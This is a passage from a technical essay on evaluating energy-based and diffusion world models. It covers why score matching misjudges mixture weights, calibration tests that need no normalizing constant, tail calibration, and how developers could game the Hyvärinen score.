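Neural networks make the same mistake in training. Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, trained a network with 2,048 hidden units to match the gradient of a mixture of two bell curves, using fresh samples at each of 300,000 steps. The network learned the distribution when the curves were close together, but when they were far apart it learned both shapes almost perfectly and gave them the wrong relative weights.

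One remedy, which Wenliang, Sutherland and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Learning Deep Kernels for Exponential Family Densities*, is to sort the data into clusters, fit a model to each cluster, and weight each model by its number of data points. This is easy when the clusters are obvious, but they warn it may be difficult in high dimensions, where data are sparse and the clusters are not fully separate. Wenliang and Kanagawa instead added noise to the data and flattened the model to compensate before comparing their gradients. This made the comparison more sensitive to the weights, but it still couldn't reliably identify the true weight of 50%.

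Wrong weights do not matter for tasks that use the gradient only locally. For example, Wenliang and Kanagawa note that a model with the wrong weights may still remove noise from an image well.

### Discrete outcomes with no likely neighbor

The discrete rules compare an outcome with its neighbors, so they have the same problem when two likely outcomes share no likely neighbor. "Los Angeles" and "San Diego" differ in two words, and changing only one of them gives "San Angeles" or "Los Diego", which almost nobody writes. Pseudolikelihood scores the model's prediction of each word given the other. After "Los", "Angeles" is nearly certain, and a model can predict this correctly even if it gives a higher probability to the city that the text mentions less often.

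For example, the two cities could be 00 and 11, with true probabilities of 80% and 20%, and each mixed pair could have a probability of one in a million. If a forecaster gets the mixed pairs right but gives each city 50%, the KL divergence is again 0.193 nats. The pseudolikelihood divergence is 0.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the ratio matching divergence is 4.5 × 10⁻¹² because it squares the differences between these tiny probabilities.

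Counting outcomes two changes apart as neighbors fixes this example, but in long texts or images the likely outcomes may be many more changes apart. When a masked diffusion language model hides both words of the city's name, the network has to predict the first word from the rest of the text, so its loss depends directly on how often each city appears.

### When a small Fisher divergence is enough

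For some forecasts, a small Fisher divergence does guarantee a small KL divergence. The guarantee is the log-Sobolev inequality, which gives a forecast Q a constant C such that, for every smooth truth P,

KL(P, Q) ≤ C × Fisher divergence(P, Q).

For a bell curve with variance v, the smallest such C is v. The two sides are equal when the truth is the same curve shifted by a distance m, because the KL divergence is then m²/(2v) and the Fisher divergence is m²/(2v²). If the energy curves upward in every direction at least as sharply as the energy of a bell curve with variance v, C is at most v. The Hyvärinen score is therefore a good substitute for log loss when the energy has a single, sharply curved valley.

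Koehler and colleagues point out that C depends on the forecast, not on the truth. This helps a judge, who has the forecast but knows the truth only through data. The size of C also shows how bad the two-scenario case is. For the forecast with equal curves at −5 and 5, C must be at least 0.193/0.0000023, or about 83,000. With the curves at −7 and 7, it must be nearly ten billion.

The same constant limits how slowly Langevin dynamics can approach the model's distribution. With infinitely small steps, the KL divergence between the sampler's current distribution and the model's falls by at least a factor of e every C/2 units of time. This guarantee is nearly useless when C is large, which usually happens because a high ridge separates two valleys. So a ridge that traps the sampler in one scenario also makes the Hyvärinen score insensitive to the scenarios' weights. Switching to the energy score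 doesn't easily solve the problem for an energy-based model, because the model's samples would come from the same sampler.

Koehler and colleagues found a close parallel for discrete outcomes. A constant relates the KL divergence to the pseudolikelihood divergence, and a large constant corresponds to slow mixing by a sampler that redraws one part of the outcome at a time. For the forecast of the two cities, the constant must be more than 200,000, and a sampler that changes one word at a time would almost never move from "Los Angeles" to "San Diego".

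### The cost in data

The Hyvärinen score is strictly proper for these mixtures, so minimizing it would give the right weights with unlimited data. The amount of data needed depends on which parts of the model we are estimating. Suppose we know both bell curves, centered at −5 and 5, and want to estimate only their weights. If the true weights are equal, minimizing the Hyvärinen score takes more than half a million times as many outcomes as maximum likelihood to reach the same precision.

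Koehler and colleagues prove a more general result for a density with two peaks at −a and a, each resembling a standard bell curve. They give the model an extra parameter that moves weight from one side to the other. For some combination of the parameters, the large-sample variance of score matching then exceeds that of maximum likelihood by a factor of at least a constant times e^(a²/8). Doubling a from 5 to 10 multiplies this lower bound by about 12,000. In simulations with 100,000 samples, score matching did much worse than maximum likelihood as a increased toward 7. When they removed the extra parameter, the two methods did about equally well on the same density. The remaining parameter couldn't change the balance between the peaks, so the model couldn't get the weights wrong, as a large neural network can.

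Score matching can also be inefficient without separate scenarios. Koehler and colleagues tested it on a single bell curve with fine ripples, whose density is proportional to exp(−y²/2 − sin(ωy)). As the ripples became finer, score matching estimated their height less accurately, while maximum likelihood remained accurate. The slope of a finely rippled density is hard to fit because it changes rapidly from place to place.

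The exact condition for score matching to equal maximum likelihood in large samples comes from Nagai and Yano (2026), in *The geometry of Stein's method of moments*. For a model with one parameter θ, let g(y) be the derivative of log q(y) with respect to θ. Score matching is fully efficient if and only if

Δg + ∇log q · ∇g = −c g

for some constant c. The left side is the average rate at which g changes as Langevin dynamics moves y, so the condition says that this rate must be proportional to g itself. With several parameters, the left side for each g has to be a linear combination of all of them. When θ is the mean m of a bell curve with variance v, g is (y − m)/v and the condition holds with c = 1/v.

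Score matching needs 46% more data than maximum likelihood for the density proportional to exp(−θy⁴), which has a flatter top than a bell curve. Replacing the fourth power with higher even powers raises the requirement toward three times the data that maximum likelihood needs. These losses are modest next to a factor of half a million, and they suggest that score matching is a reasonable choice when a density has one smooth peak.

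Nagai and Yano also recover part of the loss by adding correction terms built from random neural networks. With 1,000 outcomes from the flat-topped density, four such networks typically reduced the squared error by 25%, compared with 31% for maximum likelihood. Eight networks were less reliable, and the worst of ten random choices nearly tripled the error.

In later work, Nagai and Yano extend the condition to ratio matching and pseudolikelihood. They prove that pseudolikelihood is fully efficient for every Boltzmann machine with up to three bits. This includes the two-city example, even though the pseudolikelihood divergence there is almost zero, because efficiency describes what happens with unlimited data. Once every combination has appeared, the best fit under pseudolikelihood reproduces the observed frequencies exactly, as maximum likelihood does. But until a mixed pair appears, which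 takes half a million outcomes on average, every split between the cities fits equally well under pseudolikelihood. A proof of efficiency is therefore no evidence that a method gets the weights right on a data set of realistic size.

### Adding noise at many levels

If we add enough noise to the outcomes, the two bell curves widen until they overlap. Outcomes in the middle are then common, and the slope there depends on the weights. Adding noise also leaves the weights at 80% and 20%, unlike other ways of smoothing. Wenliang and Kanagawa warn against raising the density to a power, as some annealing methods do. Taking the square root of this density, for example, changes the weights to 67% and 33%.

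The connection to log loss is exact. Let P_t and Q_t be the truth and the forecast after adding independent normal noise with variance t. Then

d/dt KL(P_t, Q_t) = −Fisher divergence(P_t, Q_t).

Koehler and colleagues credit this observation to papers by Guo and Lyu in 2009. For one variable, it follows from the fact that noise spreads a density the way heat spreads along a rod, so the rate of change of p is ½p″ and that of q is ½q″. Write w for the slope of log(p/q). Differentiating the integral of p log(p/q) and integrating by parts gives

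−½ ∫ p (log p)′ w dy + ½ ∫ p (log q)′ w dy = −½ ∫ p w² dy,

which is minus the Fisher divergence. Under mild conditions, enough noise makes the two distributions indistinguishable and the KL divergence goes to zero. Adding up all the decreases along the way recovers the original KL divergence:

KL(P, Q) = ∫₀^∞ Fisher divergence(P_t, Q_t) dt.

A shifted bell curve confirms the formula. The Fisher divergence is m²/(2(v + t)²) at noise level t, and its integral is m²/(2v).

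For the 50–50 forecast, the Fisher divergence rises from 0.0000023 without noise to a peak of about 0.005 at a noise variance of about 7. Noise with a variance below 1 contributes less than a thousandth of the total of 0.193, and noise with a variance above 100 contributes about a fifth. The ordinary Hyvärinen score uses only the noise-free value, at t = 0, which is almost zero.

To compute log loss without Z by adding up Hyvärinen scores over noise levels, a judge needs the gradient of the blurred forecast at each level. For an energy-based model, the blurred weight at a point is an average of exp(−E(y)) over all the outcomes that noise could have moved there. With little noise, this average covers a small neighborhood, but with a lot of noise it covers nearly every outcome, so it is about as hard to compute as Z.

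Diffusion models avoid this integral by training a network to supply a gradient at every noise level, with denoising score matching as the loss. But the forecaster then submits a series of gradients, which need not come from blurred versions of a single distribution. Wenliang and Kanagawa note that this approach conflicts with training a single energy-based model. It can produce samples with the right weights, because the noisy stages determine which scenario a sample belongs to, even while the energy at the lowest noise level has the wrong weights.

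OuYang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a mixture whose true weights are two-thirds and one-third. Setting the left-hand weight anywhere between 20% and 80% leaves the gradients at a low noise level nearly identical. The same change visibly alters the outputs of a classifier that distinguishes noise levels, so they add their diffusive classification loss.

### What the 2024–2026 results add

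Qin and Risteski (2024), in *Fit Like You Sample*, study training at many noise levels on data from a mixture of bell curves that all have the same shape. They prove that, with a suitable combination of noise levels, the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the number of variables and the distance between the curves. Without added noise, it can grow exponentially. However, according to a later paper by Luo and Hashemi, this result concerns estimating the curves' positions when their weights are already known.

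*Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) studies a model in which each response comes from one of two regression lines that mirror each other. The analyst knows neither the slope nor how often each line applies (the weights). The paper proves that score matching over the whole range of noise levels estimates the slope and the weights as efficiently as maximum likelihood in large samples, provided that the signal remaining at the highest noise level shrinks to zero as the data grow.

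No single noise level is enough. Luo and Hashemi show that, at any fixed level, the training signal for the weights disappears as the lines move further apart. Very heavy noise also hides everything except the average. In the bell-curve example the average is −3, which could also come from weights of 65% and 35% on curves at −10 and 10. Intermediate noise levels are needed to tell these possibilities apart.

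The most direct evidence on weights comes from *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues, July 2026). It defines a sensitivity index as the smallest ratio of the denoising loss (measured from its minimum) to the squared error in the weight. Dividing the loss by this index gives an upper limit on the squared error. For two equally shaped bell curves nine standard deviations apart, the squared error is at most about four times the loss, however many variables there are. A loss of 0.0001 would guarantee a weight within about two percentage points of the truth.

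That guarantee depends on the noise schedule, which determines how quickly the process moves through the noise levels. The weights affect the gradients mainly in the band of levels where the scenarios merge. If the schedule moves through that band too quickly, each sample has only a few coarse steps in which to settle into a scenario. Dennehy and colleagues demonstrated this with two bell curves in ten dimensions, one with a weight of 60%. They supplied the exact gradients to rule out training errors, and generated samples in 100 steps. As they changed the schedule to lower the sensitivity index, the weights in the samples became more biased and more variable, but the center and shape of each curve stayed accurate.

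They then trained diffusion models on compressed images of handwritten ones and eights, 40% of which were ones. With a standard linear schedule, the share of ones in the generated images was off by 1% of its true value. A schedule that cut the sensitivity index to a tenth raised the error to 31%, or about 12 percentage points, though the images looked just as good. Dennehy and colleagues warn that methods for generating samples quickly, which often use few steps and specially chosen schedules, may favor some scenarios over others in the same way.

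Using many noise levels therefore repairs the main defect of score matching, at least for samples, but the repair can fail. Inspecting individual samples won't reveal the failure, but counting the ones and eights reveals it immediately. The energy score would also detect an error this large.

Dennehy and colleagues proved the explicit limit on the weight error only for mixtures of bell curves. Calculating the sensitivity index also requires the true weight and the true gradients. They had to use trained models in place of the true gradients for the digits. For a world model trained on real video, nobody knows the true weights either.

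### A test for large world models

None of these experiments involves a large world model, and real futures may not form separate scenarios. Light braking lies between hard braking and no braking, and if it is common enough, it connects the two. Predicting in short steps may also help. A tenth of a second after a driver touches the brake, the car is almost where it would have been anyway, so the two futures still overlap when the model assigns their probabilities. But a pedestrian either steps into the road or doesn't, and a model that predicts several seconds at once may face a wide gap between those futures.

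An experiment in a simulator could settle much of this. Researchers would choose how often the car ahead brakes from the same starting situation, say in 1%, 10% or 40% of runs, and train a full-sized model on the resulting video without giving it these percentages. They would compare the true frequencies with those in the model's samples, under several noise schedules and numbers of steps. If the model supplies energies, they would also estimate each scenario's total weight from them, because the samples and energies can imply different weights.

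A judge could test a score on real data by adding a known error to the trained model. The judge adds a smooth term to the model's energy that multiplies the weight of every braking future by ten and leaves the details of each scenario unchanged. The Hyvärinen score then changes only for outcomes in the region where the added term rises or falls, so the judge can count the test outcomes there. If there are hardly any, the original and altered models get the same average score, and that score is no evidence for either model's chance of braking. The same check works for any other score the judge can compute for both models, and it doesn't require knowing the true frequency of braking.

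## Does a good score guarantee calibrated event probabilities?

Someone who acts on a world model's 1% chance of a collision needs collisions to follow about 1% of such forecasts. Log loss comes closest to guaranteeing this. If the average KL divergence is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average error in any event's probability to √(0.02/2), or 0.1. The event's calibration error is the average gap between each forecast probability and how often the event happens when the model gives that probability. It is also at most 0.1, because grouping forecasts with the same probability can cancel errors but can't add to them.

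This guarantee requires a small divergence, but the judge observes only the score.

### An average score is not a certificate

The divergence can't be determined from the average log loss alone, because the loss also includes the unknown entropy. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69 nats if the outcomes are fair coin flips, in which case the forecast is perfect, but also scores 0.69 if the outcomes follow a pattern that someone else could predict with certainty.

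If another model has a lower expected log loss, then the first model's divergence from the true distribution is at least as large as the difference between their losses. But a model can have a lower expected log loss than every model it is compared with and still have a large divergence.

When outcomes are discrete, entropy is never negative, so the divergence can't exceed the expected log loss. This bound is useful only if outcomes are nearly predictable. For an event that always has a 10% chance, even a perfect forecaster's expected log loss is 0.325 nats, and a loss that low guarantees only that the forecast probability is within 0.40 of the true one.

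The expected Hyvärinen score has no lower bound. It is negative for a forecaster who reports the true density, and fine ripples in that density can make it arbitrarily negative. However low a model's score is, a perfect forecast might have scored far lower.

### Calibration and relabeling

A judge can remove the unknown entropy by comparing a forecaster's expected loss before and after replacing each stated probability with another, such as turning every 90% into 80%. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) call this replacement post-processing in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*. They show that, under any strictly proper loss, a forecaster of a yes-or-no event is perfectly calibrated if and only if no post-processing lowers its expected loss.

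The proof concerns all the occasions when the forecaster says v. If the event happens on a fraction v of them, propriety implies that no other single number would give a lower expected loss. If it happens on some other fraction, announcing that fraction instead lowers the expected loss.

The overconfident forecaster in the first section said 90% when the chance of rain was 80%, and 10% when it was 20%. Relabeling those forecasts as 80% and 20% lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16. The 0.01 difference is exactly the forecaster's miscalibration, and the judge can estimate it without knowing how predictable the weather is.

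With limited data, the judge can't test every possible relabeling, because a sufficiently jagged one would fit the noise. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only adjustments that change no faster than the stated probability itself. Let g be the most that such a relabeling can lower the expected Brier score. To measure miscalibration, they multiply each error y − f, where f is the stated probability, by a weight between −1 and 1 that varies equally smoothly with f. The smooth calibration error c is the largest average that any such weights can produce. They prove that

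c² ≤ g ≤ 2c.

For the overconfident forecaster, c is 0.04 and g is 0.01. If no smooth relabeling lowers the Brier score by more than 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

Błasiok and colleagues prove similar inequalities for a wide class of proper losses, although the adjustment has to suit the loss. For log loss, they adjust the log-odds instead of the probability.

Training on a proper loss doesn't always produce calibration, as one of their examples shows. An event happens in half of all cases. A measurement x is spread evenly between −1 and 3 when the event happens, and between −3 and 1 when it doesn't. The event's true chance is therefore zero when x is below −1, 50% from −1 to 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve, and the curve with the lowest log loss gives the event about 67% at x = 0.5, where the true chance is 50%, and about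 90% at x = 1.5, where the event is certain. Logistic regression could also forecast 50% everywhere, which would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher log loss.

Deep networks can represent many relabelings by adding a layer or two. Błasiok and colleagues suggest, as a heuristic, that this is why large networks trained on log loss are often well calibrated. Their explanation also requires a low loss on new data. An earlier generation of image classifiers, for example, memorized small training sets and was poorly calibrated.

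The relabeling test requires a stated probability for the event. An unnormalized model doesn't supply one.

### The gap that local scores leave

The probability of an event A under an energy-based model is a ratio of two integrals:

Q(A) = ∫_A exp(−E(y)) dy / ∫ exp(−E(y)) dy.

The Hyvärinen score uses the slope and curvature of the energy at the outcomes that occurred. It does not evaluate the two integrals that determine an event's probability, which depend on the energy everywhere.

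In principle, the relabeling argument also works for whole distributions under the Hyvärinen score, because the proof uses only strict propriety. But the improvement may be too small to measure. For the forecaster who gave 50% each to two well-separated bell curves with true weights of 80% and 20%, correcting the weights lowers the expected Hyvärinen score by only 0.0000023. OuYang and colleagues show that matching higher derivatives of the log density doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying the density by a constant on one isolated region leaves all derivatives of the log density there unchanged.

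Event probabilities are safer when the log-Sobolev constant C of the forecast is small. Combining that inequality with Pinsker's gives

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(C × Fisher divergence / 2).

Suppose the forecast is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C, so C is 4. If the Fisher divergence is 0.005, the KL divergence is at most 0.02 nats and no event's probability is wrong by more than 0.1. A forecast that is 0.4°C too warm has this Fisher divergence, and its largest error for any event is 0.08, so the bound is fairly tight. For the forecast with two equal curves, C is at least 83,000, so the same guarantee would require a Fisher divergence below 0.00000024.

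The judge can sometimes calculate an upper limit on C from the forecast's energy, but can't observe the Fisher divergence, because the Hyvärinen score includes the unknown entropy. Koehler and colleagues partly avoid this problem by proving an upper limit on the expected KL divergence of a model fitted by score matching. The limit depends on the number of outcomes, the complexity of the model family and the largest C in it. It applies when the family contains the true distribution, and it can be much higher than the actual divergence. For a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean known to lie between −1 and 1, it takes thousands of outcomes to guarantee an expected divergence of at most 0.02 nats, though about 25 are enough in practice.

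### Checks that need no rival

Some tests compare forecasts directly with outcomes. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that anyone can check whether a new observation falls inside a predicted interval without knowing the true parameters behind it.

The most common check for a single variable uses the probability integral transform (PIT), F(y), which is the forecast probability of a value no higher than the outcome y. If the forecasts are correct, PIT values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat. If too many fall near the ends, the forecasts are too narrow. F(y) is another ratio of integrals. For one town's temperature in a model of a whole weather map, both integrals run over every other variable on the map.

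A rank histogram checks calibration using only samples from the forecasts. For each forecast, the evaluator draws, for example, nine samples and counts how many fall below the outcome. If the forecasts are correct, each count from zero to nine is equally likely. For an energy-based model, this tests both the sampler and the energy function.

Both checks are weak because they pool all occasions. A forecaster who ignores today's weather and always issues the long-run distribution still gets a flat histogram. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) adds that forecasts can be calibrated overall but overconfident about the intensity of high-impact events.

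### A calibration test that uses only gradients

*Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (Glaser, Widmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs neither Z nor samples from the model. It tests a stronger kind of calibration, in which the outcomes on all occasions with the same forecast follow that forecast. A model calibrated in this sense gives calibrated probabilities for every event, including events not chosen in advance.

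The test rests on integration by parts. Let u(y) be the slope of the forecast's log density q, and let h be any smooth, bounded function. If outcomes follow q, then

average of u(y)h(y) + h′(y) = ∫ (q′h + qh′) dy = 0,

because q vanishes at both ends of the range. The judge can compute the left side from the outcomes and the slope, and a value away from zero reveals an error. For bell curves, simple choices of h detect familiar mistakes. With h = 1, the average slope is zero only if the forecast has the right mean. With h = y − m, where m is the forecast mean, the average is 1 minus the ratio of the true variance to the forecast variance. A forecast half as wide as it should be gives −3.

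Glaser and colleagues test a huge family of such functions at once by comparing pairs of occasions. For occasions i and j with one variable, they compute

k(Qᵢ, Qⱼ) × [uᵢuⱼ l + uᵢ ∂l/∂yⱼ + uⱼ ∂l/∂yᵢ + ∂²l/∂yᵢ∂yⱼ],

where uᵢ is the slope of forecast i at its outcome yᵢ, l measures how similar the two outcomes are, and k measures how similar the two forecasts are. For a calibrated model, the expected average over all pairs is zero. If similar forecasts tend to be wrong in similar ways, it is positive. The judge rejects calibration when the average exceeds a level that a calibrated model would exceed only 5% of the time, and estimates that level by randomly reweighting the data.

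The weight k must also be computable without Z. The judge draws points from a fixed base distribution, such as a standard bell curve, and computes the log-density gradients of both forecasts at each point. The weight is exp(−D/(2s²)), where D is the average squared difference between the gradients and s sets how quickly the weight falls as D grows. For smooth forecasts on a bounded range and suitable choices of k and l, the expected average is zero only if the model is calibrated.

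The experiments used simulated data and bell-curve forecasts of one to five variables, with 100 datasets per setting. For calibrated forecasts, the false alarm rate stayed at about 5%. In one task, the forecasts greatly overstated the variance for some inputs, and the test detected this almost every time with 256 or more data points. An earlier test by Widmann and colleagues did better with fewer points. It had an advantage in this task because the averages it requires over the model's distribution have exact formulas here. In another task, where the forecasts missed a slight bend in the relationship between x and y, the two tests did about equally well.

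The earlier test rejected calibrated models too often when it estimated its averages from two samples per forecast, drawn with a poorly tuned version of Langevin dynamics. Poor sampling can't cause this error in the gradient test, because that test uses no samples from the model. None of these experiments used a real energy-based model or a forecast with separate scenarios.

Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that their test inherits the weaknesses of other methods based on log-density gradients. For the 50–50 forecast, the average of u(y)h(y) + h′(y) differs from zero by less than 0.000003 for any h between −1 and 1, so detecting the difference would take many millions of outcomes. Choosing a better base distribution doesn't help, because the judge still measures the errors only where outcomes fall. Points between the two curves let the judge distinguish a 50–50 forecast from an 80–20 one,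 but this affects k, not where the errors are measured. Comparing how the forecasts change under a diffusion process might help, though Glaser and colleagues don't know whether this would give a valid k.

| Check | What the model must supply | Errors it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| PIT histogram | distribution function | errors that cancel across occasions |
| Rank histogram | samples | errors that cancel across occasions |
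| Gradient test | log-density gradient | wrong weights on separate scenarios |
| Relabeling test | probability of one chosen event | errors about other events |

Passing any of these tests shows only that the data revealed no error of the kind the test can detect.

### Asking the question directly

A developer who cares about a particular event can train the model to answer a yes-or-no question about it, as in Bengio's Scientist AI program. With only two possible answers, the normalizing constant Z is the sum of two weights. The judge can apply log loss or the Brier score and then run the relabeling test.

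Good answers to such questions don't show that the rest of the model is right. Suppose a network predicts whether the car ahead will brake and also assigns energies to complete trajectories. Multiplying the weight of every braking trajectory by ten doesn't change the network's direct predictions or their score, but a planner that uses the trajectories would get the wrong probability of braking. To test the trajectory energies, the judge has to derive the probability of braking from them, by sampling or by estimating both integrals, and score that probability.

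A model's separate answers may also contradict one another. It could be calibrated for collisions within five seconds and for collisions within ten, yet in some situations give a 3% chance of a collision within five seconds and a 2% chance within ten. Because calibration describes an average over the situations in the test, a calibrated model can still understate the risk of particular actions. A planner that picks the action with the lowest stated risk will tend to pick those actions.

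### No proper score controls the tails

The probabilities of rare events are hard to check, even directly. If an event has a 1% chance, 10,000 cases contain about 100 occurrences, give or take 10, so the measured frequency is within about 10% of the true value. A one-in-a-million event requires 100 million cases for the same relative accuracy. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that evaluating rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

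Some properties of the tail are beyond the reach of any proper score. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove this by mixing a little of a heavy-tailed distribution H into the true distribution P. Let the forecast be M = (1 − λ)P + λH. If outcomes followed M, propriety would make M at least as good a forecast as P:

(1 − λ)S(M, P) + λS(M, H) ≤ (1 − λ)S(P, P) + λS(P, H).

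Propriety also makes S(M, H) at least S(H, H). Substituting this and rearranging gives

S(M, P) − S(P, P) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(P, H) − S(H, H)].

The left side is the penalty for forecasting M when the truth is P. If the bracket is finite, the penalty goes to zero as λ does. But the far tail of M decays as slowly as the tail of H, however small λ is.

Suppose a river rises more than y meters above normal with probability e^(−y). A forecaster gives 99.9% weight to this correct distribution and 0.1% to one that exceeds y with probability 1/(1 + y)². The forecast probability of a rise of more than 20 meters is about 1,100 times too high, but the expected penalty for this error is less than 0.0002 nats under log loss and about 0.00000003 meters under the CRPS.

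The theorem covers properties such as the largest possible outcome and the rate at which the tail decays. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which a proper score can evaluate. A proper score can also evaluate the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold, because exceeding it is a yes-or-no event. But a model can get such probabilities wrong with almost no effect on its overall score.

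### Training for calibrated extremes

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, studied how often this happens in practice. They call a forecaster tail calibrated at a threshold if outcomes exceed the threshold as often as predicted on average, and those that do are spread evenly across the quantiles of the forecast distribution above the threshold.

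A simulation shows that minimizing a score may not produce calibrated probabilities. One forecaster was calibrated overall but not in the tail and had a log loss of 1.53. Another was calibrated only in the tail and had a log loss of 1.58. The mixture of the two with the lowest log loss gave the first forecaster a weight of 72% and lowered the loss to 1.52, but it was not calibrated either overall or in the tail.

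Wessel and colleagues then forecast wind speeds three days ahead at 124 UK weather stations, with a threshold of 12.5 meters per second that only about one observation in 40 exceeded. One model used linear formulas to set the parameters of a bell curve cut off at zero, another used a neural network to set them, and the third was a neural network that generated samples. The researchers trained each network design 100 times from different random starting points. Within each design, the CRPS and overall calibration hardly varied, but tail calibration varied widely. Some of the bell-curve networks were reasonably calibrated for strong winds and others were badly miscalibrated, but it was almost impossible to tell them apart by their CRPS.

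They tried three additions to the CRPS during training. The first, a penalty on overall miscalibration, increased miscalibration in the tail (strong winds) by 10% in the linear model and 59% in the bell-curve network, but reduced it by 33% in the sample-generating network. The second penalizes tail miscalibration directly, and the third adds another CRPS that counts only wind speeds above the threshold. The table shows how the last two changed the results relative to training on the CRPS alone, so negative numbers are improvements.

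| Model | Addition to the loss | CRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | tail penalty | +4.8% | +187% | −65% |
| Linear | CRPS above threshold | +0.1% | +14% | −45% |
| Bell-curve network | tail penalty | +0.1% | +16% | −2% |
| Bell-curve network | CRPS above threshold | +0.1% | −10% | −49% |
| Sample-generating network | tail penalty | +1.0% | +42% | −57% |
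| Sample-generating network | CRPS above threshold | +0.2% | −1% | −49% |

The linear model's overall miscalibration was small to begin with, so the 187% increase is less serious than it looks. The extra CRPS seems the better choice here because it roughly halved tail miscalibration in all three models with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Wessel and colleagues had too little data to test higher thresholds, where wind damage may be greatest.

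Developers can also correct a finished model. In *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) use held-out data to adjust the predicted chance of exceeding a chosen threshold, then reshape the distribution above it so that outcomes fall evenly across the predicted tail. The relative probabilities of outcomes below the threshold stay the same. On the whole, across eight standard datasets, this improved calibration at the threshold but somewhat worsened proper scores and overall calibration. The method needs the forecast's distribution function or samples from the forecast, so the developer of an unnormalized model would first have to estimate the integrals or run a reliable sampler.

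## Can an outsider use these scores to compare and audit models?

A developer who needs a good score to win a contract or pass a safety review has much more reason to game it than one who trains a model for internal use. Propriety guarantees only that no forecast in a specified class scores better on average than the true distribution. A developer can game a proper score, including the Hyvärinen score, by finding forecasts outside that class or forecasts with errors that a test of realistic size is unlikely to expose.

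### Beating the truth with a rippled density

The Hyvärinen score is proper only among densities smooth enough for log q to have a second derivative everywhere. Suppose a forecaster ignores this condition, divides the range of outcomes into cells of width w, and makes the log density in each cell a downward parabola, −(y − c)²/(2v), where c is the middle of the cell. The slope jumps upward where neighboring parabolas meet, so the graph looks like a row of arches.

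Inside a cell the slope is −(y − c)/v and the curvature is −1/v. Outcomes spread evenly over a narrow cell have an average (y − c)² of w²/12, so the average score is

−1/v + w²/(24v²).

With v = w², this equals −23/(24w²), which falls without limit as the cells narrow. The forecaster can add the same ripples to the logarithm of any density. Suppose the temperature follows N(20, 4) and the cells are 0.1°C wide.

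| Forecast | Average Hyvärinen score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| N(20, 4), the truth | −0.125 | 0 |
| N(20, 4) with ripples | −96 | 0.0007 |
| N(0, 4) | 12.4 | 50 |
| N(0, 4) with ripples | −83 | 50 |

A forecast that is 20 degrees too cold scores 83 points better than the truth. The ripples change the density by at most 12% within a cell, so they barely change the log loss.

The arches win because the judge never applies the penalty for the kinks. At each kink the slope jumps up by w/v, and integration by parts counts that jump as a penalty. Averaged over the cells, the penalty is 1/v, which cancels the reward of −1/v. But an outcome has zero probability of landing exactly on a kink, so the penalty never enters the score. Here a term is missing in every cell, whereas in the exponential example of Parry and colleagues, where a forecast of infinitely long waits scored best, the missing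 term was at the boundary.

A density with a sharp peak has the opposite problem. The Laplace density, proportional to exp(−|y|/b), scores 1/(2b²) at every outcome except the peak, so a forecaster gets a better score by overstating b than by reporting it honestly. Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015), in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"*, list the Laplace distribution among those the score doesn't work for. Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"*, accept the point and say it deserves further attention.

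### Smooth ripples and rounded data

Requiring smooth densities makes the score proper again, but a rippled forecast can still appear better than the truth in a finite test. Suppose the forecaster replaces each kink with a smooth bend a ten-millionth of a degree wide. About one outcome in a million lands in a bend, where the score is about 100 million. That adds 100 to the expected score, which makes the rippled forecast worse than the truth. But a test with 10,000 outcomes has a 99% chance of missing every bend, in which case the judge reports an average of −96 with a small standard error.

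If the judge's data are rounded, the forecaster doesn't need sharp bends. Suppose a thermometer reports temperatures to the nearest 0.1°C. The forecaster multiplies an honest density by exp(0.1 cos(2πy/0.1)), a wave that peaks at every value the thermometer can report. At those values the wave's logarithm has zero slope and a curvature of −395, so every score falls by 395, although the density changes by only about 10%. The same trick works on digital images, whose pixels usually take one of 256 brightness levels. A judge can prevent it by adding random noise about as wide as the rounding step and asking for a forecast of the noisy reading.

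Developers can run into these problems by accident. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. An energy made only of ReLUs and weighted sums consists of straight pieces, so its computed curvature is zero. That leaves only ½|∇E|², which on its own rewards collapse. Adding a quadratic term y²/(2v) to the energy lets the network produce the arches exactly, because adding a straight line to a parabola only shifts its peak. *Score-Based Quickest Change Detection and Fault Identification for Multi-Stream Signals* (2025) assumes a differentiable log-density gradient, which rules out such networks.

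Smooth activations satisfy the condition, but with large weights they can bend almost as sharply as a ReLU, so an auditor has to check more than the type of activation. One safeguard is to limit curvature. If log q curves downward no more sharply in any direction than the log density of a bell curve with variance v₀, a forecast of d variables can't score below −d/v₀. This limit also excludes honest forecasts that curve more sharply than it allows.

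An auditor can also compare the reported curvature with the actual change in slope between two points. Over several arches the slope returns to where it started, so the average curvature is about zero, although the software reports −1/v at nearly every point. The auditor has to try several distances between the points because the width of the cells is unknown. Denoising score matching also avoids the exploit because it uses only the slope. Ripples can only add to its expected penalty, but it grades a forecast of the blurred outcome.

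### Units and coordinates

A regulator can't set a pass mark for the Hyvärinen score, such as −5, without also specifying the outcome's units, because multiplying every outcome by c divides the score by c².

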